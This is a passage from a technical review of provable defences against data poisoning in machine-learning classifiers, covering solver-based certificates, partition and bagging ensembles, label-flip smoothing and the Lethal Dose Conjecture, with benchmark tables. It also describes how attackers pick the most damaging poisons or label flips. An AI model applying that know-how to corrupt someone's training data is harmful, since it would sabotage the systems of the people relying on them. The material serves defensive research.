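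xᵢ − εsᵢ ≤ x̃ᵢ ≤ xᵢ + εsᵢ and Σᵢ sᵢ ≤ n

keep the altered input x̃ᵢ within the budget. More variables of the same kind record whether each neuron is active at each step and whether each training example still has a positive loss. Further constraints link each step's weights to the previous ones, and a last group records the final model's prediction for each test input. The solver then maximises the number of wrong predictions.

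As it searches, the solver tracks the harm done by the worst attack it has found and a proven upper limit on the harm any attack can do. The limit is a valid certificate at any point in the search. When the two values are equal, the solver has found the worst possible attack and the exact harm it does.

This makes the method sound and complete, whereas interval arithmetic is only sound. In the single-weight example, interval arithmetic gave no false guarantee, but it failed to certify the input of 0.85, even though no attack could change its prediction. An exact solution would certify that input too, and some attack within the budget can change any prediction it cannot certify.

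The models that Sosnin and colleagues could solve are tiny. All of them are single linear layers:

- For Iris, a set of flower measurements, they used 80 training examples with four features each, and let the attacker replace eight of them arbitrarily.
- For Diabetes, they used 320 patients with ten features. The attacker could shift 50 of the training labels by up to 0.5, and the best attack made the training loss oscillate instead of settling.
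- For the half-moons, they used 100 training points, nine features and flipped labels. The solver proved its answer optimal within an hour only for five flips or fewer, and beyond that it gave a valid but possibly loose limit.

Existing incomplete methods, including interval bounds, certified 0% of test predictions in all of these settings. The comparison disadvantages interval bounds, because they need large batches and these training sets have at most 320 examples. Still, it shows that a certified accuracy of zero can be uninformative about the model.

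The program can cover clean-label attacks, though none of the reported experiments alters only the inputs. Scale is the greater obstacle, because the number of 0-or-1 variables grows with the product of neurons, batch size and training steps. A network with 300 hidden neurons, trained for 3,125 steps on batches of 128, would need about 120 million such variables, and the difficulty of solving the program can grow exponentially with that number. For now, exact certification is more useful for checking where methods that need less computation lose precision than for protecting a deployed model.

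### Decision trees

A decision tree classifies an input through a series of tests, such as whether an email has more than three links. The learner builds the tree greedily, choosing at each point the test that best separates the classes in the remaining data. In *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* (2019), Drews and colleagues track every way poisoned data could change these choices.

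This is easier than following a network's weights because the choice of question at each point depends only on counts. If 40 of the emails that reach a point are spam and five are not, allowing at most ten insertions or deletions limits how much those counts can change, and therefore how much each question's score can change. The proof keeps every question that might score best and follows the test input down all the resulting branches. If every branch ends in the same answer, the prediction is certified. The number of possible branches multiplies with depth, much as intervals widen with training steps.

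Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2024) class this as a deterministic certificate against arbitrary insertions and deletions in *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*. The certificate therefore also covers clean-label poisons, but it can't take advantage of the small size of the change to each input.

### Very wide networks

QPCert, a certificate by Gosch and colleagues, takes that limit on each change into account. It covers the clean-label case, in which the attacker changes the inputs of some training examples by at most δ and leaves the labels alone. It uses a mathematical shortcut for networks with very wide layers instead of following the training steps.

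For such a network, the neural tangent kernel measures how strongly training on one example affects the output for another. It is the average, over random starting parameters, of the product of the two examples' gradients. Write Q_ij for its value on examples i and j. An infinitely wide network trained with the hinge loss and a penalty on the last layer's weights ends up with the same predictions as a support vector machine that uses this kernel. The prediction for a test example t is the sign of

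Σᵢ yᵢ αᵢ Q_ti,

where αᵢ is the weight that the machine gives to training example i. Training a support vector machine is a convex problem, so a fixed set of equations and inequalities describes its solution.

Gosch and colleagues first bound how far any allowed change to the inputs could move each Q_ij. They then search within those bounds for the kernel values, and the matching weights αᵢ, that bring the prediction closest to changing sign. They write this search as a mixed-integer program with linear constraints. If the prediction keeps its original sign even in this worst case, it is certified. The program needs two binary variables for each labelled training example but none for training steps or neurons, so it suits problems with few labels.

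They therefore tested it on graphs, where items are linked to one another and only a few have labels. One task used Cora-ML, a network of scientific papers, with ten labelled papers in each of two classes and 1,215 unlabelled ones. Another used WikiCS, with 20 labelled items and 4,640 unlabelled ones. The attacker could alter between 1% and 100% of the items open to attack. Even when the attacker could alter every labelled item, certified accuracy stayed above zero if the allowed change δ was small. A certificate that allows arbitrary changes would always give 0% there, since the attacker could rewrite the whole labelled set. Networks that used the links had higher certified accuracy than a network that ignored them. Comparison with real attacks showed that the bounds were close to tight for small δ and looser for larger δ.

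The guarantee is exact for the support vector machine and for a network of infinite width. For a real network whose narrowest layer has h neurons, the outputs differ from the machine's by an amount of order (ln h)/√h, with high probability. That expression is 0.22 for a thousand neurons and 0.014 for a million, so a prediction near the boundary may not have a valid certificate in a network of ordinary size. The training also has to match the theory, which rules out most image classifiers as people actually train them. (MCML, the Munich Center for Machine Learning, lists a related method that gives exact kernel certificates against flipped labels.)

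### A barrier around the bad models

*Robustness Certificates for Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks* (Taheri, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2025) uses a method from control engineering for showing that a machine can't enter a dangerous state. It treats the network's parameters as the state and the training data as the input that changes it. Parameters are unsafe if test accuracy has fallen by more than a chosen amount.

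The proof needs a function B, the barrier, that gives a number to each setting of the parameters. If B is low at the start, high throughout the unsafe region, and never rises in a training step while the attacker stays within the budget, then training cannot end in the unsafe region. *Probabilistic Robustness Certificates against Adversarial Attacks* (Taheri and Zamani, 2026) adapts the idea to training with random elements. In this version, B is at most 1 − ρ at the start and at least 1 in the unsafe region at the end, and its expected value never rises. Its expected value at the end is therefore at most 1 − ρ. If B is also never negative, the probability that it is 1 or more at the end is at most 1 − ρ, so the final model is safe with a probability of at least ρ.

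The budget fits clean-label attacks well because labels stay correct, each input may move by at most δ, and the attacker may alter any number of examples. The same method covers evasion, in which the attacker alters test inputs. Taheri and colleagues report certified values of δ above zero on MNIST, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-10. However, these certificates are distributional, so they limit only the fall in accuracy over the whole test set.

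Barrier certificates are also weaker proofs than interval bounds. Nobody can write down a suitable barrier function B for a deep network, so Taheri and colleagues train a second network to act as the barrier, using examples of poisoned training runs. They then use a statistical argument to show, with a stated confidence, that the barrier conditions rarely fail on new runs drawn in the same way as the examples. But an attacker looks for runs where the conditions do fail, and a method such as gradient matching may produce one that would almost never appear in the sample.

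## Voting over models trained on separate parts of the data

In a voting defence, the defender trains many models on different parts of the data and assumes that a single poison gives the attacker full control of any model trained on it. The proof only has to count how many models the attacker could control, so it holds for networks of any depth. Proofs based on interval bounds or barrier functions instead need a limit on how far poisons can move a network's parameters, which is hard to obtain for a deep network.

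### Deep Partition Aggregation

The simplest version is Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA), by Levine and Feizi. It has three steps:

1. A hash function, which is a fixed rule for turning an example into a whole number, assigns each training example to one of k parts. For pictures, the rule adds up all the pixel values, divides by k and takes the remainder.
2. The defender trains one base classifier on each part, so no two base classifiers share an example.
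3. Each base classifier votes on the test input, and the class with the most votes wins. If two classes tie, the one with the lower number in the list of classes wins.

The proof takes only a few lines. Inserting or deleting one example changes the contents of one part. It therefore changes at most one base classifier, and at most one vote. The most harmful change moves a vote from the winning class c to a rival c′, which narrows the gap between them by two. After r insertions or deletions, the gap is still at least

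n_c − n_c′ − 2r,

where n_c and n_c′ are the original numbers of votes. The certified radius is therefore half the gap to the closest rival, rounded down. If the rival would win a tie, the defender first subtracts one from the gap.

Suppose k = 50 and the test picture is the bird that an attacker wants the model to call a dog. With the current training set, 35 base classifiers vote "bird", 10 vote "dog" and five vote for other classes. Twelve insertions or deletions could at worst change the count to 23 for "bird" and 22 for "dog", and a thirteenth could reverse the result. The radius is therefore 12, whichever class wins ties.

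An altered picture counts as two changes and can change the votes of two models, because its new pixel sum may move it to another part of the data. A radius of 12 therefore covers six altered pictures, including clean-label poisons, but it is no larger when the attacker can change each pixel only slightly.

### Keeping the models separate

The proof fails if one example can affect several base classifiers. Suppose the defender assigned the training pictures in order, the first to part 1, the second to part 2 and so on. An attacker who inserted one picture at the start would shift every later picture into a different part, and all 50 votes could change. The hash must therefore depend only on the example, not on its position or the size of the training set. It doesn't have to be secret, because the proof already assumes that every poison lands where it does the most harm. An attacker who knows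 the hash can easily steer a poison into a chosen part by adjusting a few pixels, but this doesn't weaken the guarantee.

Training must also be deterministic. If it used fresh random numbers each time, a base classifier could change its vote even though its part of the data had not changed, and the number of changed parts would no longer limit the number of changed votes. The order of the examples matters too, because gradient descent gives slightly different results when it processes them in a different order. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the examples within each part by their pixel values and fix each part's random seed in advance.

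They also had to remove a less obvious way for one poison to affect every base classifier. The training code they started from normalised each picture with averages computed over the whole training set, even when it trained on a small part of it, so one poison would have slightly shifted the inputs to every classifier. Their version computes the averages separately for each part.

### More voters or better voters

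The defender has to choose k, the number of voters. The radius can never exceed k/2, so a small k rules out large certificates. But each base classifier trains on only 1/k of the data, so a large k makes the voters less accurate. The table gives Levine and Feizi's results for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs in 43 classes. The median radius is the largest budget at which at least half of the test images are correctly classified and certified.

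| Dataset | Parts (k) | Examples per part | Accuracy of one base classifier | Accuracy of the vote | Median radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.20% | 44.52% | none |
| GTSRB | 50 | 784 | 73.94% | 89.20% | 20 |
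| GTSRB | 100 | 392 | 35.64% | 55.90% | 4 |

With 1,000 parts, CIFAR-10 has no median radius because the vote gets fewer than half of the test pictures right even without an attack.

Voting corrects many of the individual classifiers' errors. When the MNIST training set is split into 3,000 parts, the average base classifier is wrong about half the time, but the vote is right 93% of the time because the wrong votes are spread across the nine other digits.

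With k parts, the certified radius is roughly k/2 times the vote gap, measured as a share of all votes. On MNIST, going from 1,200 to 3,000 parts cuts the median gap from about 75% to 34% of votes, but there are 2.5 times as many votes, so the median radius still grows a little. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 to 250 parts cuts the median gap from about 36% to 4%, so the median radius shrinks even with five times as many votes. At a budget of 20, however, 250 parts still certify more CIFAR-10 images than 50 parts do.

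Ordinary ensembles make a different trade-off. They aim for accuracy, and each model may train on half of the data, so a single poisoned example would reach about half of the voting models.

### Drawing the parts at random

Bagging, an older way of building an ensemble, trains each base classifier on a random sample of the training set, drawn with replacement. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020) proved in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* that it also gives certificates against poisoning.

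Suppose the training set has n examples, each base classifier trains on s of them, and the attacker alters r. The chance that a random sample contains at least one altered example is

q = 1 − (1 − r/n)^s.

At worst, every model with such a sample switches from the winning class A to the runner-up B. If p_A and p_B are the shares of all possible samples whose models vote for A and B, the prediction is stable when

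p_A − p_B > 2q.

On MNIST, with 60,000 examples and samples of 100, altering 100 examples gives q = 15.4%, so A has to lead by 30.7 percentage points. By Jia and colleagues' formulas, a lead of 18.1 points is enough against 100 insertions, and 15.4 points against 100 deletions. The sample size controls the same trade-off as the number of parts in DPA. Larger samples make the base classifiers more accurate but are more likely to contain a poisoned example.

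There are too many possible samples to train a model on each, so the defender must estimate p_A and p_B. Jia and colleagues trained 1,000 models and set their error margins so that all the certificates for the 10,000 test pictures hold at once with 99.9% confidence. If the estimates can't separate the top two classes, the method gives no answer. With samples of 100 training examples, certified accuracy on MNIST was 91.1% against 100 poisoned examples. On the easier task of telling 1s from 7s, bagging certified 96.95% of test pictures against 50 poisoned examples. Two earlier certificates, one based on private training and the other on randomised smoothing, certified none.

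Bagging and DPA count altered pictures differently, which affects how their results compare. Wang and colleagues report that on CIFAR-10, at budgets of ten and 20, DPA certifies over 46% and about 34% of test pictures, while methods with random selection certify less than 40% and 25%. This comparison is fair if the attacker inserts pictures. But Jia and colleagues count an altered picture as one change, while DPA counts it as two. Ten altered pictures therefore require a DPA budget of 20, at which it certifies about 34%, and its advantage may disappear. On MNIST, bagging certifies 91.1% against 100 altered examples and DPA with 1,200 parts certifies 86.45% at a budget of 200, although the two used different networks.

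Random samples have a small advantage over separate parts because two poisons sometimes fall into the same sample, and the attacker wastes one of them. Levine and Feizi calculated that with 60,000 examples and 50 per model, 200 poisons reach at most 16.7% of the models in a fixed partition and 15.4% of those trained on random samples. A fixed partition, however, gives certificates with no chance of error.

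Jia and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be certified without assumptions about the learning algorithm. For any larger number of poisoned examples, some learning algorithm has the same vote shares but a prediction that an attacker could change. This result applies to proofs that use only the overall vote shares, and a defender who has trained the models knows more than those shares.

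### Letting the parts overlap

Wang and colleagues use this extra knowledge in Finite Aggregation. They split the training set into kd small parts, where d is a whole number such as 16, and copy each part into d of the kd training sets, one for each base classifier. Each base classifier trains on about 1/k of the data, and each poison reaches 1/k of the base classifiers. Both fractions are the same as when k classifiers train on separate parts, so they don't show any improvement.

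Finite Aggregation improves on DPA because the attacker has less control over which base classifiers each poison affects. In DPA, an attacker can aim each poison at a single classifier that votes for the winner, narrowing the gap by two votes each time. In Finite Aggregation, each poison reaches a fixed group of d classifiers, some of which may not vote for the winner. If the attacker wants the runner-up to win, changing a classifier's vote narrows the gap by two if it voted for the winner, by one if it voted for a third class, and by zero if it already voted for the runner-up. The defender adds up these values for every small part of the data and finds how many of the most damaging parts the attacker would have to poison to close the gap.

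For example, with k = 50 and d = 16 there are 800 base classifiers. Suppose 560 vote "bird", 160 vote "dog" and 80 vote for other classes, in the same proportions as before. The gap is 400 votes. If each poison could reach 16 "bird" voters, it would narrow the gap by 32, and the radius would be 12 again. If instead the most damaging groups each contain 13 "bird" voters, one "dog" voter and two voters for other classes, each poison narrows the gap by at most 28, and the radius rises to 14.

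On CIFAR-10 with k = 50 and d = 32, Finite Aggregation raised certified accuracy at a budget of ten from 46.44% to 50.31%, with almost no change in ordinary accuracy. The new certificate increased the radius for 38% of test images, by 1.18 on average. At a budget of 20, the gain in certified accuracy was only 0.57 percentage points. The largest gain on any dataset was 4.77 points, for traffic signs. The main drawback is that the defender has to train d times as many models.

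If d could grow without limit, each example would join each training set independently with probability 1/k, which is close to bagging. Wang and colleagues therefore see DPA and the random methods as two extremes of one family. They suggest the random methods do worse partly because their certificates use only the overall gap.

### A run-off between the top two classes

A plurality vote also discards some of what the base classifiers have learned. A base classifier that votes "aeroplane" for the bird still scores every other class, and its scores for "bird" and "dog" show which of the two it favours. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) therefore adds a second round. The first round finds the two classes with the most votes, and in the second every base classifier votes for whichever of the two it scores higher.

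The certificate is more complicated than for DPA, because an attacker can change the result in three ways. They can move second-round votes from the winner to the runner-up. They can knock the winner out in the first round by getting two other classes past it. Or they can take first-round votes away from the runner-up, so that a third class reaches the second round and beats the winner there. The defender calculates how many poisons each route needs and takes the smallest number. For the second route with DPA's partition, each poison can move one vote from the winner to one of its two rivals, which narrows the winner's lead over that rival by two and over the other by one. A short recursive calculation finds the attacker's best way to divide the poisons between the two rivals.

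Suppose 50 base classifiers give "bird" 20 votes, "dog" 15, "cat" 10 and "frog" 5, and "bird" wins ties. DPA's radius is two, because three poisons could put "dog" ahead. Now suppose "bird" would beat "dog" by 31 to 19 in the run-off, and "cat" by 34 to 16.

- Reversing the run-off against "dog" takes seven poisons.
- Knocking "bird" out in the first round takes six, because both "dog" and "cat" have to pass it.
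- Getting "cat" into the run-off and making it win there takes ten.

If "frog" is no easier to promote than "cat", the attacker needs at least six poisons and the radius is five.

The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with k = 50. In the rows labelled "boosted DPA", the defender trains several networks on each part with different random seeds and averages their scores, so each part still has one vote. An anonymous reviewer of the run-off paper suggested this variant.

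| Method | Networks trained | Budget 5 | Budget 10 | Budget 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA | 50 | 58.07% | 46.44% | 19.36% |
| DPA with run-off | 50 | 59.80% | 49.09% | 21.30% |
| Finite Aggregation, d = 32 | 1,600 | 61.31% | 50.31% | 19.93% |
| Finite Aggregation with run-off | 1,600 | 62.56% | 52.55% | 21.97% |
| Boosted DPA, 16 networks per part | 800 | 61.00% | 50.94% | 25.97% |
| Boosted DPA, 32 networks per part | 1,600 | 65.77% | 60.89% | 46.95% |
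| The same with run-off | 1,600 | 65.99% | 61.51% | 47.61% |

The run-off by itself adds about one to three points to DPA and Finite Aggregation here, without extra training. With 250 parts, DPA gains up to about four points. The run-off can slightly reduce accuracy when there is little or no poison, because it also counts the preferences of models that don't recognise the picture.

Rezaei and colleagues report improvements of up to 27 points over Finite Aggregation, but almost all of that comes from the boosted networks. At a budget of 20, boosting raises certified accuracy from 19.93% to 46.95%, and the run-off adds less than one point. Going from 16 to 32 networks per part raised certified accuracy by 21 points in this case, but hardly changed it on the traffic signs, and going from 8 to 16 hardly changed it on CIFAR-10 with 250 parts. Averaging more networks usually brings diminishing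 gains, so the 21-point jump needs an independent check.

### Certifying a whole test set

A single attack has to use the same poisons against every test picture, so it may do less damage than the separate radii for each picture suggest. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, calculate the largest number of predictions that one attack can change at once. They write this as an optimisation problem in which every variable is 0 or 1. The resulting collective certificate puts an upper bound on the total damage to a test set but doesn't identify which predictions are safe.

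Chen and colleagues also propose hash bagging, which replaces bagging's random draws with a deterministic rule based on a hash. This controls how many models each poisoned example can affect, whereas in ordinary bagging some examples appear in more samples than others by chance.

How much a collective certificate adds depends on how differently the models vote from one picture to the next. For a single insertion or deletion, Wang and colleagues measured a gap of about one point for DPA on CIFAR-10 with 50 parts. The gap shrank to 0.42 points for Finite Aggregation with d = 32, and there was no gap on MNIST.

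### Limiting when poisons arrive

A limit on the number of poisoned examples is a poor fit for a service that collects new data every day, since an attacker with many accounts might upload thousands in a week. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (2023) instead limits the attack's earliness (how long ago it began) and duration (how long it lasted). Its defence, Temporal Aggregation, trains base classifiers on data from different periods and combines their votes.

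Suppose a service trains one model on each month's data and takes a vote among the latest 24 models. For some input, 17 vote for one answer and 5 for the runner-up. An attack that began within the last five months could have affected only five models, so the original answer would still lead by at least 12 to 10, even if the attacker replaced all the data from those months. If each model trained on three months of data, a one-month attack could affect three models.

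As with DPA, the defender can calculate the certificate from the votes alone. But the certificate holds only if attackers can't forge the dates, and it doesn't cover an attacker who has been adding a few poisoned examples every month for years.

### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

Apart from the boosted result, these successors each raise certified accuracy by a few points. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) propose a limit on how much further any defence could go. For a given test input, let n be the smallest number of clean examples from which some learner can classify it correctly with reasonable reliability. They conjecture that if the training set has N examples, an attacker can make any learner's answer on that input no better than a random guess by changing only about N/n of them, up to a constant factor. The attacker knows the distribution of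 the clean data and can both insert and delete examples.

If a learner needs 1,000 pictures before it can recognise a particular bird, for instance, then no defence could protect that bird in a training set of 50,000 against more than about 50 poisons, times the constant. Intuitively, any 1,000 pictures drawn from the poisoned set would be likely to contain a poison. Gao and colleagues had shown that learning can survive when the poisoned share of the data shrinks towards zero as the training set grows. The conjecture puts the threshold at a share of about 1/n, where n is the number of examples the learner needs for a given test input.

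Wang and colleagues support the conjecture with proofs for three simplified problems.

The first case has k clusters of inputs, one for each of k classes. The learner only has to find out which label belongs to which cluster, which takes about k examples. An attacker can swap the labels of two classes throughout the training set, which changes a fraction of the data on the order of 1/k. Any learner that treats all label names alike will then swap the two classes in its predictions.

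The second problem has m unrelated inputs, and the learner has to memorise a label for each. The learner needs about m examples before the test input is likely to be among them, and the attacker has to change only the copies of that input, which make up about 1/m of the data.

The third problem is closer to real classification. There are k classes, and the inputs in each follow a bell curve around that class's centre, with the same width for every class. The learner has to find the centre nearest to the test input. The number Δ is small when the two nearest centres are almost equally far from that input. Wang and colleagues prove that a learner needs at least about k/Δ clean examples, and that poisoning a fraction of about Δ/k of the training data defeats any defence.

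They also give a more general argument. Suppose two worlds have slightly different data and different correct answers for the test input, and an attacker can turn data from one world into data from the other by changing a share δ of the examples. Then no learner can do well in both worlds. Without an attack, a learner needs at least about 1/δ examples to tell the worlds apart.

Both this argument and the bell-curve proof give a minimum number of clean examples but don't show that this number is enough. This gap matters when the clean data are noisy. Suppose people label an ambiguous picture "dog" 51% of the time and "cat" 49% of the time. A learner needs about 2,500 labels to identify the majority with 84% reliability. With a million labels, N/n is 400, but an attacker would have to flip about 10,000 labels to reverse the majority. The mismatch grows as the majority gets narrower, so no fixed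 constant can account for it. Taken literally, the conjecture appears too pessimistic for such narrow majorities. It is more plausible where a modest number of clean examples is enough to determine the answer, as in the first two problems.

### Better learners as a defence

Where the conjecture holds, DPA is already close to the best possible defence. The defender can make each part just large enough for the most efficient learner, which gives N/n voters, and a clear majority among them has a radius proportional to N/n. Finite Aggregation has the same property. No new voting rule could then improve on them by more than a constant factor, so a much larger radius would require a learner that needs less data.

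Wang and colleagues tested this by changing only how the base classifiers were trained, using stronger augmentation, smaller batches and more passes through the data. The new base classifiers were about as accurate as the old ones with half as many training images on CIFAR-10, and with between a quarter and a third as many on the traffic signs. The defender could therefore split the data into more parts without making the base classifiers worse. At similar certified accuracy, DPA could tolerate roughly twice as many poisons on CIFAR-10 and more than three times as many on the traffic signs. These experiments don't test the conjecture itself, since DPA would benefit from better base classifiers whether or not a stronger defence exists.

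The conjecture also implies that any defence that clearly beats DPA must contain a more efficient learner. One candidate was a certified defence that classifies a picture by the labels of its nearest neighbours, using a fixed description of the edges in each picture. It tolerated far more poisons than DPA when the defender could accept low accuracy. Wang and colleagues built a base classifier on the same description and used it in DPA, which then reached similar robustness. The advantage had come from knowledge about pictures built into the description rather than from a better way of combining votes.

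Pretrained networks are another source of such knowledge. Jia and colleagues greatly increased bagging's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by training its base classifiers on features from a network pretrained on ImageNet. Like the other certificates that rely on a pretrained network, this one does not cover poison in the pretraining data.

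## Guarantees against flipped labels and why clean-label poisons escape them

An attacker who can only flip labels leaves every training picture intact, so a defender can make good use of the pictures. Levine and Feizi certify at least half of the CIFAR-10 test pictures against 392 flipped labels. Their defence against arbitrary changes certifies the same share against only nine insertions or deletions, which covers four altered pictures. Clean-label attacks alter the pictures and keep the labels, so they violate the assumption behind the 392-label guarantee.

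### Adding noise to the labels

Rosenfeld and colleagues apply randomised smoothing to the labels. Suppose there are two classes, and the defender flips each training label with probability q before training each model. Let p be the winning class's share of the vote on one test input, over all possible noisy versions of the labels.

Now suppose an attacker has changed r labels before the defender adds the noise. This changes the probabilities of the different noisy versions, and the proof measures the change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how easily one can tell two distributions apart. An unchanged label contributes nothing. A changed label has its original value with probability 1 − q in one distribution and q in the other, which contributes (1 − 2q) ln((1 − q)/q). The labels are independent, so the contributions add up:

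KL = r (1 − 2q) ln((1 − q)/q).

To reverse the prediction, the attacker has to bring the winner's share down from p to one half. Training a model and reading off its answer cannot make the two distributions easier to tell apart than they already were. The KL divergence must therefore be at least as large as the one between a fair coin and a coin that lands heads with probability p, which is −½ ln(4p(1 − p)). The prediction is stable as long as

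r ≤ −ln(4p(1 − p)) / [ 2(1 − 2q) ln((1 − q)/q) ].

For p = 0.99, the attacker needs a divergence of 1.61. If q = 0.4, each flipped label adds 0.081, so the certificate covers 19 flips. If q = 0.1, a single flip adds 1.76, which already exceeds 1.61, so the certificate doesn't cover any flips.

More noise usually lowers p, so it is not always better. Suppose a learner predicts the majority label among 101 training labels, all of which are "cat". With q = 0.4, the vote share is about 98% and the formula certifies 15 flips. With q = 0.1, the vote share is so close to 100% that the formula again certifies 15. An attacker would need 51 flips in both cases. The formula certifies far fewer because it uses only the vote share and takes no account of how the learner works.

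Part of the shortfall comes from the KL divergence. Rosenfeld and colleagues also describe an exact calculation of the worst case for a given p, which takes longer but certifies roughly twice as many flips. With p = 0.99 and q = 0.1, one flip could reduce the winner's share to 91% at worst, so the exact calculation certifies that flip, while the simpler formula certifies none.

### Smoothing without training thousands of models

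Training a new model for every noisy version of the labels would be impractical, so Rosenfeld and colleagues use least squares, which fits a linear model by minimising the squared error. The defender first turns each picture into a list of features. If X holds the features of the training pictures and t those of the test picture, the model's score is

Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ, where α = X(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ t.

Here yᵢ is the label of example i, and λ is a penalty that keeps the model's weights small. The numbers αᵢ depend on the pictures but not on the labels, so the defender computes them once. The score is a weighted sum of independent random labels, and the Chernoff bound limits the probability that the score falls on the wrong side. The defender never has to draw a random label, so the certificate holds with certainty.

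If 1,000 sampled models all gave the same answer, a defender could claim with 99.9% confidence only that p exceeds 99.3%. With two classes and q = 0.4, that would certify the answer against 22 flips. On CIFAR-10, Rosenfeld and colleagues certified half of the test pictures against 175 flips with q = 0.12. By their formula for ten classes, that requires the probability of a wrong answer to be below 10⁻⁵⁵⁰, which no amount of sampling could establish. They had to use a high-precision arithmetic library to handle such small numbers.

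The next table shows their results for telling handwritten 1s from 7s. A simple attack on the undefended network flipped the labels it estimated to be most influential, so a better attack could lower that network's figures further.

| Flipped labels | Undefended network, accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy, q = 0.3 | Certified accuracy, q = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 94.0% | 78.6% |
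| 100 | 91.6% | 89.2% | 75.4% |
| 500 | 46.7% | 74.7% | 70.0% |
| 1,000 | 15.0% | 57.3% | 65.6% |
| 2,000 | 0.7% | 40.9% | 59.5% |

A model that always predicts "1" would have a certified accuracy of about 50% at every budget, so the guarantee is useful only where certified accuracy is well above that. It is therefore useful against a few hundred flips but not much use against 2,000.

Harder datasets needed much less noise. On Dogfish, Rosenfeld and colleagues set q to 0.0001 and certified 81.3% of the test images against 23 flips. Their simple attack needed no more than 23 flips to fool the undefended model on over 99% of the images. When they attacked their own classifier on the 1s and 7s, its accuracy stayed within ten percentage points of the certified figure, so the certificate is not very loose for that model.

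### Voters that share their features

Least squares limits the defender to linear models. Levine and Feizi avoid this with semi-supervised DPA, a version of Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA) for flipped labels. Each base classifier is still trained on the labels of only one part of the training set, but it can use all the pictures, because the attacker has not changed them. On CIFAR-10, they first use SimCLR to train an encoder, a network that turns pictures into features. SimCLR needs no labels, because it trains the encoder to give similar features to differently cropped and coloured versions of the same picture. Each base classifier is then a linear model trained on these features and its own share of the labels.

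The defender also divides the data differently, sorting the pictures by their pixel values and assigning them to the parts in turn instead of hashing each example. Labels don't affect this order, so flipping one changes only one part and at most one vote. The certified radius is again half the gap in votes, but the budget now counts flipped labels, each as one change.

| Parts (k) | Labels per part | One base classifier, ordinary DPA | One base classifier, shared features | Vote, shared features | Median radius, label flips |
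|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 56.39% | 89.06% | 90.89% | 25 |
| 250 | 200 | 35.17% | 86.25% | 90.33% | 124 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 23.20% | 75.83% | 89.02% | 392 |

The three middle columns give accuracy without an attack. With 1,000 parts, each base classifier has about five labels per class. That is far too few for a network that has to learn image features from scratch, but often enough for a model that only has to label groups of similar pictures. The defender can therefore use many more base classifiers with little loss of accuracy. For 50 parts, the median radius is 25, the largest that 50 base classifiers allow.

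Levine and Feizi got a more extreme result on the 1s and 7s, where a specialised version of the method reached 95.5% certified accuracy against 5,952 flipped labels, nearly half of the training set. The images presumably fall into two clear groups even without labels, so the labels are needed only to identify which group is which, and a small majority of correct labels is enough for that.

### Using what each voter can withstand

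The proof for DPA assumes that one flipped label is enough to change a base classifier's vote, which is often far too pessimistic. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) replaces this assumption with a calculation for each base classifier. Its method, EnsembleCert, uses the number of flips needed to make each base classifier vote for each class to find the fewest flips that would change the overall result.

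Suppose seven of ten voters vote "bird", three vote "dog", and "bird" wins ties. The attacker has to turn three "bird" voters into "dog" voters, so DPA's radius is two. Now suppose turning the three weakest "bird" voters would take 4, 6 and 9 label flips. If no other route takes fewer flips, the attacker needs 19, and the radius is 18.

With many voters and classes, checking every combination would take far too long. Mohgaonkar and colleagues prove that the defender need only calculate, for each rival class, how many flips would put it ahead of the current winner. If a third class overtook both, it would be at least as easy to promote, and the search would find it separately. Each calculation is a form of the knapsack problem, in which one picks items that reach a required total value with the lowest combined weight. It is quick to solve here because each changed vote can narrow the gap by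 only one or two.

The flip counts for each voter come from a second method, ScaLabelCert. It relies on the same shortcut as QPCert, in which a very wide network behaves like a support vector machine with a fixed kernel. Such a machine has a setting, C, that caps the weight of each training example. If C is small enough, every example reaches the cap whatever its label is. In the two-class case the prediction is then the sign of

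Σᵢ yᵢ Q_ti,

where Q_ti is again the kernel's value for the test input and training example i. The attacker's best strategy is now obvious, which is to flip the labels that contribute most to the current answer, starting with the largest. If the contributions are 4, 3, 2, 1 and −1, they add up to 9. Flipping the label behind the 4 brings the total down to 1, and flipping the one behind the 3 as well makes it negative. The exact radius is therefore one. For the majority of 101 equal labels, this method would give the true answer of 50 flips, where the smoothing formula gave 15.

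This calculation is easy because a very small C fixes the influence of every training example in advance. Gupta and colleagues proved that finding the smallest successful set of flips for linear classifiers is NP-complete when the learner can choose any linear classifier that fits the poisoned labels, since each flip can then change the influence of all the other examples. They also found that a single prediction can be fragile without this restriction. In a collection of thousands of handwritten digits, changing the labels of two training examples from "0" to "4" allowed a linear classifier to read a particular 0 as a 4.

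Mohgaonkar and colleagues' headline result is that using a hundredth as many parts raises the median number of flips they certify on CIFAR-10 by up to 26.5%. The median is 219 flips with ten parts and 173 with 1,000, both using kernel regression with a strong penalty on large weights. Levine and Feizi certified 392 flips with 1,000 parts, even though Mohgaonkar and colleagues take the median only over correctly classified pictures, which can only raise it. On MNIST, Mohgaonkar and colleagues' regression model certifies a median of 356 flips with 12 parts and 82 with 1,200, while Levine and Feizi reached 485 with 1,200.

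The result shows that splitting the data can waste the robustness of a stable model. When the penalty was weak, the base classifiers were easy to change and more parts gave a larger certified radius, as in earlier work, but when it was strong, more parts gave a smaller one. A single support vector machine trained on all of CIFAR-10 could still be certified on some images at 1,000 label flips, whereas a vote among 1,000 classifiers can never certify more than 500.

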